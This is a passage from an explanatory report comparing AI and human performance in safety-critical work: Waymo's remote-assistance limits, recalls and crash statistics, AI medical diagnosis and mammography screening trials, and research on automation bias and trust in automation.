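Asking for help is sensible for one uncertain car, but the cars all relied on the same staff. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. The staff would receive about 13 requests a minute, so the cars would hardly wait. If each car instead needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the queue will grow until half the cars are waiting at any moment, each for about ten minutes. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real fleet.

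Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early on and that they had worked in smaller outages. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, thought the problem looked more like a failure of operational management than of the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), it can also now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting a check.

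### One fault in thousands of cars

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo that had driven around a stopped school bus. The agency had media reports of only one incident, but the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded that other similar incidents were very likely. One human driver's offence would reveal little about what other drivers do.

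Waymo found the cause that month, according to its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Older features kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The older features became dangerous only in combination with the new prediction method, so testing either alone might not have revealed the fault.

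All 3,067 recalled cars had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to it and no collisions.

Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road but slowed instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that, that same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 affected cars could drive. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

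The other recall concerned robotaxis entering closed freeway work zones. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 entries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, then seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, as we would expect if cars with the same weakness met the same closures.

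| Recall | Cars | First event mentioned | Remedy on every affected driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (temporary restriction) |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

### Does one fix correct every car?

Waymo installed the school-bus fix across its fleet in 12 days. No authority could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly, and the five who passed the bus in Austin would each have to learn the lesson separately. A temporary restriction can be even faster, as the response to the flooded road shows. If the fix works, this speed is a large advantage of identical software.

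A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 school bus violations and schools in Atlanta six.

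The regulator's statement is strong evidence that the update did not solve the whole problem. The update could still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the fix and 3 a month for eight school months afterwards, the fix would have cut the rate by 70%, yet 24 of the 44 incidents, or 55%, would have come after it. NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

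The later incidents may also have had other causes. Waymo's fix stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of the bus's way, but it wouldn't correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant, like the one in Austin in January. NHTSA will examine the causes in its query and has not yet found that the remedy was inadequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Cars can commit violations without being cited, so this doesn't settle whether the remedy was adequate.

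The freeway incidents are another reason for caution, because Waymo's first response didn't deal with every way of entering a work zone. After the six entries in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs on ramps, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

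An update can also spread a new fault as quickly as a fix, which is how the school-bus problem began. Waymo's overall crash rate could still be lower than human drivers', but an average over past miles can't rule out a new fault in the next release.

Developers can limit this risk by installing each release on a few cars first. Suppose a fault causes an average of one incident per 10,000 days of driving by a single car, and engineers take eight weeks to find and correct it after the first incident. They can expect about 17 more incidents in that time if all 3,000 cars in a fleet have the release, but only about one if 150 cars have it. However, the first incident would take an average of 67 days to appear among 150 cars, compared with about three days in the whole fleet. A developer that ended the trial after a month would probably see no incidents and install the faulty release on every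 car.

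## Crash and diagnosis records of people and AI compared

Waymo's recalls revealed particular faults in its cars, but they don't show whether the cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers overall. Researchers compare crash records to find out. City driving is one of the few safety-critical jobs that AI has done alone for long enough to allow that comparison. Researchers have also compared AI with doctors at diagnosis, although many of those comparisons come from tests rather than ordinary work.

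### Waymo's cars against the average driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault. It publishes the percentage difference and the number of crashes avoided, from which we can work out the rest:

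| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8%. That implies about 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.948) and 3 that occurred. Judging by the city figures, one was in Phoenix and two were in the San Francisco area.

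Three serious crashes are so few that chance could have strongly affected the count. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more equally often. The 95% range for the true average is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the range for the reduction is much narrower, at about 79% to 85%.

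Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and it classifies a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report. Five more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%. Waymo's cars would still have far fewer serious crashes than the average driver, but the exact percentage is less certain than it looks.

### Making the two records comparable

Companies that run driverless cars have to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate of crashes causing any injury from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it may understate its advantage there.

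Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 1 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, it should be compared with a rate of 4.2, which is what human drivers would average with the same mix of streets. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would therefore have a higher rate than the unadjusted human average, but less than half the adjusted one.

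Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it counts human-driven vehicles the same way. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

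People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the time of day because it has only annual averages for how much people drive in each area. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little, so it doesn't measure how they compare with people at 65 mph. It doesn't cover driving in snow either, which rarely falls in these five areas.

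A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to injure, which may also bias the comparison with human-driven cars, but this can't explain most of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removes trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding missing ones to the human total.

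The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. After removing events on private property, events under manual control and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car, they had 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

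Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, again leaving out freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, it was 81% lower.

The researchers' judgements were subjective, but they could be checked against police involvement. The original reports mentioned police in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The researchers also counted every "maybe" as a crash, which if anything made Waymo look worse.

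Teoh and colleagues found that in rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars struck the other vehicle only twice and were struck 13 times. They were struck 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, which is some evidence against the idea that they brake too abruptly for the people behind them, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Two very different figures for San Francisco

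In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90%. These figures measure different things:

| San Francisco, per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

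Most of the gap disappears when we compare only injuries. The 35% includes crashes that only damaged vehicles, and police around San Francisco seem to record relatively few of these crashes. About 53% of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury or death, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. If many minor human crashes are missing from the San Francisco records, human drivers there look safer than they are. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the city's figure.

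The rest of the gap comes mainly from the human benchmark. Waymo's figure of 6.71 is more than five times IIHS's 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and location probably accounts for much of the remaining factor of 3.6. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

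The comparison least favourable to Waymo would set its own rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, against IIHS's human rate of 1.27, which includes only police-recorded injuries over a wider area that is probably easier to drive in. Even then, Waymo's rate would be 47% lower. The adjustments therefore affect the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, but not whether it has one.

Austin was the only city where IIHS found a higher rate for Waymo. The difference was 3% and was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it means very little. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

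### Insurance claims and dangers without a crash

Insurance claims add some information about fault, because people normally claim against the driver they hold responsible. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with people driving recent models, which have better safety features than older cars. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

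NAMIC, an association of American insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members charge different rates for automated miles, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, objects that crash studies leave out unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), he gives the example of a traffic jam that Waymo's cars caused on the Fourth of July. The criticism is fair, since neither comparison would include the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed during the power cut, or a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting a child. Both comparisons also leave out some crashes that a Waymo might cause without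 being touched, such as when one driver swerves to avoid it and hits another.

Human drivers also block ambulances and pass stopped school buses, but nobody keeps a full count. Without one, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do these things more or less often than people do.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in their study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

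Over the 271 million miles of the longer record, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes at the same rate. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal, apart from any still marked "unknown". If none were fatal, that would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because a fleet that averaged six over that distance would have none only 0.25% of the time. The evidence would be weak if all three were fatal, because such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

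The human rate may also be too high for this comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Low-speed crashes are less likely to kill anyone. Waymo's total distance is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody has died.

### Better than which driver?

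The average driver in these comparisons includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the results may not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Streetsblog USA goes further and considers the human benchmark far too low. By contrast, GHSA, an association of American state road safety offices, objects in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes large numbers of deaths.

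Nobody can calculate the crash rate of alert drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert. But a hypothetical example shows how much it might matter whether AI is compared with alert drivers or average ones. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles and account for half of all crashes. Alert drivers then have the other half of the crashes over nine-tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is about 56% of the average.

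| Waymo's cars compared with | The average driver | An alert driver, under this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 95% fewer | 91% fewer |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes, all four cities (Teoh and colleagues) | 68% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes, San Francisco (Teoh and colleagues) | 35% fewer | 17% more |

Waymo still has the better record on serious injuries when it is compared with an alert driver instead of an average one. An alert driver would have to avoid about 95% of the average driver's serious crashes to match it. Alert drivers do better than Waymo on minor crashes in San Francisco, although the human crash figure there is probably too low even before it is adjusted for alertness.

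Some laws already set the higher standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping similarly refers to a "competent and careful human driver" in its rules on how well a system must avoid collisions.

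Regulators can't take that standard from crash statistics, so they have to work out what a careful driver could do in a particular situation. Suppose a child runs into the road 24 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph. The car needs about 9 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A careful driver who reacts in one second travels 11 metres before braking and stops about 4 metres short of the child. An AI that took 1.5 seconds to react would hit the child at about 11 mph. A driver who looked at a phone for three seconds would hit the child at full speed. The AI does better than the distracted driver but doesn't meet the careful driver standard, even if it has fewer crashes than the average driver.

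Waymo also uses this kind of test, comparing its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its car in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence than its record on real roads.

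### Why other companies can't borrow Waymo's record

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies in the study did not. Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the data, compared with Waymo's 64. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these counts which company was safer.

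Teoh and colleagues found that the types of crashes differed. T-bone collisions, in which one vehicle hits another's side, made up 29% of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. But a company's share of one type of crash can be high simply because it has few of the others. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet may do more of its driving at night than people do, which could explain why 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's. TechSpot called the difference surprising because Waymo's sensors don't all need visible light.

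Driverless cars from different companies have different sensors, software and arrangements for remote help, so a good record for one company's cars is weak evidence about another's. It is even weaker evidence about the driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, which depend on a person to supervise them. Waymo's own record might not hold in a snowy city or on freeways. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' crashes in IIHS's areas.

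### Hard cases from a medical journal

In October 2026, *Science* published a study that tested a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

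The system and the physicians each started with only part of the case. They had to ask questions and order tests, then decide when they had enough information to make a diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because in an exam someone has already selected the relevant facts and listed the possible answers.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes how MAI-DxO works. A single language model plays five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses up to three tests at a time, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks the work. One patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had once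 had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The journal publishes cases partly because they are unusual, so the physicians' 36% doesn't measure how often doctors are wrong in practice. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, notes that the comparison was with generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. As in driving, the result depends on which humans the AI is compared with. On the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday medicine, the AI's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

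Simulated patients also make some parts of diagnosis easier. They don't forget their symptoms, hide how much they drink or get worse while waiting for a test result. If the AI orders a test that the real patient never had, the simulation has to return a made-up result or none. Some of the published cases may also have been in the model's training data.

False alarms are harder to measure in such a study. Suppose 10 in 10,000 patients with weak legs have scurvy, and an AI suspects it in 90% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. The AI will find 9 of the 10 cases but also suspect scurvy in about 100 people who don't have it. A set of cases chosen for their unusual diagnoses would include the 9 successes but almost none of the false alarms. A false alarm for scurvy leads only to a blood test, but one for a brain tumour could lead to surgery.

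EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish whether the system would make patients healthier. Microsoft plans to test it with real patients at an American medical centre. Whether patients benefit will depend largely on how doctors use it. In an earlier randomised trial described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

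### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

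An important measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the scan. The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with the detection rates from Sánchez's review:

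| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to read by 44%.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't prove that AI reduces them. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept screening with AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. They can therefore claim that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure and may be better.

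Most of the additional cancers behind the higher sensitivity would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. With about 53,000 women in each group, the figures imply that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Even at the most favourable end of the range, the reduction would be about 33. Doctors might have found some of the additional cancers at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the patient, who will now have treatment she didn't need. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

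MASAI compared scan readings by two radiologists with readings by radiologists and AI together. It is good evidence for using AI to advise radiologists and decide which scans need a second reader, but it doesn't show what would happen if the AI read the scans alone.

### How much radiologists differ

Whether an AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist depends on which radiologist it is compared with. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which one AI, working alone, read mammograms better than 61% of 101 radiologists.

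That percentage gives a rough measure of how much radiologists vary compared with the AI's lead over the average radiologist. If their skill follows a bell curve, an AI that beats 61% of them is only 0.28 standard deviations above the average. A patient might therefore gain more from switching from a weak radiologist to a strong one than from an average radiologist to the AI.

The test setting also affects the comparison. In experiments where radiologists read a selected set of mammograms, AI scored 0.87 for discrimination and the radiologists scored 0.81. But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening, the two performed about equally. Radiologists may read mammograms less well in experiments, where the mix of cases is unfamiliar and their answers don't affect a patient's care.

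AI instead varies from version to version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the AI used in MASAI on scans from Norway's screening programme. The version from the trial gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist reads a scan with a lower score, so the newer version would leave about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of the interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version will probably do at least as well as the trial, but nobody has tested that version in a trial like MASAI.

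### From the average to the next case

Crash and screening records can show how often an operator fails on average under the conditions in which researchers collected them, and those conditions matter a great deal. Sánchez cites a model that was already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, its discrimination was 0.63, not far above chance.

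Comparing failure rates from such records also requires many cases. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, and Sweden screens a large part of its female population. The chemical company's reactor has a thermal runaway once in ten years. At that rate, 1,000 similar plants sharing their records would have only 100 emergencies a year. They would need 20 years to collect the 2,000 or so emergencies required for an 80% chance of distinguishing an AI that fails 1 time in 200 from workers who fail 1 time in 90. Most of the company's evidence will therefore have to come from simulators.

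A good average also does little to help predict the next failure. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, but a passenger can't tell from that figure whether today's ride is riskier than yesterday's. Breaking down the crashes by type helps engineers more. About 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Only 15 were collisions between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 of these. Engineers therefore know which kind of crash to work on, but not when the next one will happen. They know even less about serious crashes, because Waymo has had only three, too few to reveal a pattern.

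The AI's score in breast screening gives some warning about individual cases, since most cancers get a 10. But in the Norwegian scans, the version used in MASAI gave scores below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that screening had found. A radiologist who sees a score of 3 knows that cancer is unlikely, but still has to decide how carefully to examine the scan.

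## How operators come to trust automation too much or too little

The radiologist's trust in the AI partly determines how carefully they examine that scan. If they barely look at scans with low scores, they will miss the same cancers that the AI misses. If they ignore the scores altogether, the hospital gains nothing from the AI.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much *misuse* and neglecting automation that would have helped *disuse*. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both in *Trust in automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work.

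### What people base their trust on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that lead people to trust automation. *Performance* is what it does, including its track record. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. People judge one another in much the same way:

| Basis | Trust in a colleague | Trust in the chemical plant's AI |
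|---|---|---|
| Performance | She has handled every alarm well for five years | It responded correctly to 2,990 of 3,000 test alarms |
| Process | She always compares both sensors before acting | It compares the sensors in a way that engineers consider sensible |
| Purpose | She cares more about safety than about output | Its developers built it to prevent runaway reactions |

Workers can rarely see how an AI model reaches its answers, so they must base their trust mainly on its performance. Lee and See warn that trust based on only one thing tends to be fragile.

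They judge whether trust is appropriate in three ways. *Calibration* here means that a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Earlier, the term described an AI's confidence in its own answers. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether people trust each function separately and adjust their trust from moment to moment, or have one general attitude to the whole system.

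Suppose the plant's AI is right on 99.9% of alarms when the two temperature sensors agree but on only 80% when they disagree, which happens in 1 alarm in 20. Its overall success rate is 98.9%. A worker who expects about 99% success on every alarm is well calibrated on average, but trusts the AI far too much when the sensors disagree. A worker who expects 99.9% when the sensors agree and 97% when they disagree has noticed the difference, but their trust has poor resolution because it changes much less than the AI's performance does.

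### When to follow the AI's advice

In each case, a worker should follow whichever party is more likely to be right, allowing for the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose *p* is the probability that the reaction is running away, *B* is the cost of a burst vessel and *S* is the cost of a batch spoiled by opening the valve unnecessarily. The worker should open the valve if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *B*)

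If opening the valve spoils a $20,000 batch and a burst vessel costs $20 million, the worker should open the valve whenever the probability of a burst is above about 1 in 1,000. A worker who is 95% sure that the AI's warning is a false alarm should therefore still open it.

When the two mistakes are equally costly, only the probabilities matter. Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent:

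| | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Both right | 85.5% |
| Only the AI right | 9.5% |
| Only the worker right | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% |

A worker who chooses at random whose answer to use is right 92.5% of the time. Always following the AI gives 95%, and always choosing the correct answer when there is one gives 99.5%.

The choice matters only for the 14% of alarms on which they disagree. If the worker sides with the right party in a fraction *q* of those disagreements, the overall accuracy is

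85.5% + 14% × *q*

The AI is right in 68% of the disagreements, so the worker has to choose correctly in more than 68% of them to improve on the AI alone. If the worker chooses correctly in 80% of them, the pair's accuracy is 96.7%. A worker who can't tell which disagreements the AI has wrong should always accept the AI's answer, and the company then gains nothing from asking the worker.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically that a human and an AI together can outperform both alone only if one can identify and correct the other's errors. They also found a "dominance trap" in clinical studies, in which a large AI advantage can discourage people from correcting the AI. A strong AI is also harder to correct well. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would be right in 92% of its disagreements with the same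 worker. The worker would then have to choose correctly in more than 92% of those disagreements to improve on the AI alone.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

People are often poor at predicting an AI's mistakes, so a wrong recommendation can make them perform worse than no recommendation would. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods measured this effect in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10.

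Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, its annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers' 2025 article in AI Frontiers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university gives the gain as 50% to 60%.

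A fall of more than 100% is possible because the scale measures how far the AI shifted participants' concern relative to the gap between their ratings of emergency and other patients without AI, rather than counting wrong answers. If they rate emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 3 without AI, the gap is 4 points. A shift of 2.4 points in the right direction is then a 60% improvement. A shift of 4 points in the wrong direction is a 100% fall, which would lower an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 3, the same as that of a patient who needs no urgent care.

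The AI badly misjudged some cases that participants handled easily by themselves. In principle they could have corrected it, but they tended to adopt its mistakes. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

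An average can hide this problem. If an AI improved nurses' judgement by 60% for nine patients and worsened it by 110% for the tenth, the average would still be a 43% improvement. Morey and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for good, mediocre and poor predictions. Their study doesn't show how often such misleading predictions would occur on a real ward, and the participants had only ten cases to learn the AI's weaknesses.

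Experienced specialists also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
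|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Just ten correct answers were apparently enough to build trust. The table doesn't show how often radiologists follow a real AI's mistakes, because the researchers invented the suggestions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are also more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check.

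### Why pairs often do worse than the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

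When people were better than the AI, human-AI pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better on average than people alone. When the AI was better, pairs did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Pairs also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options than on creative tasks such as writing.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one research team, which used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for both. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds in photographs. If we assume that people's and the AI's errors were independent, and that the pair was always right when both partners were and wrong when neither was, we can work out how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's:

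| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Maximum, with perfect choices | 88% | 95% |
| Correct choices when only one partner was right | 60% | 86% |
| Correct choices needed to match the better partner | 69% | 61% |

People who were good at recognising birds also seem to have been good at spotting the AI's mistakes. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own, and they too often overruled the AI when it was right.

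This is a problem for safety-critical work, because companies usually install AI for tasks it does better than people. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, for example, doctors using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone.

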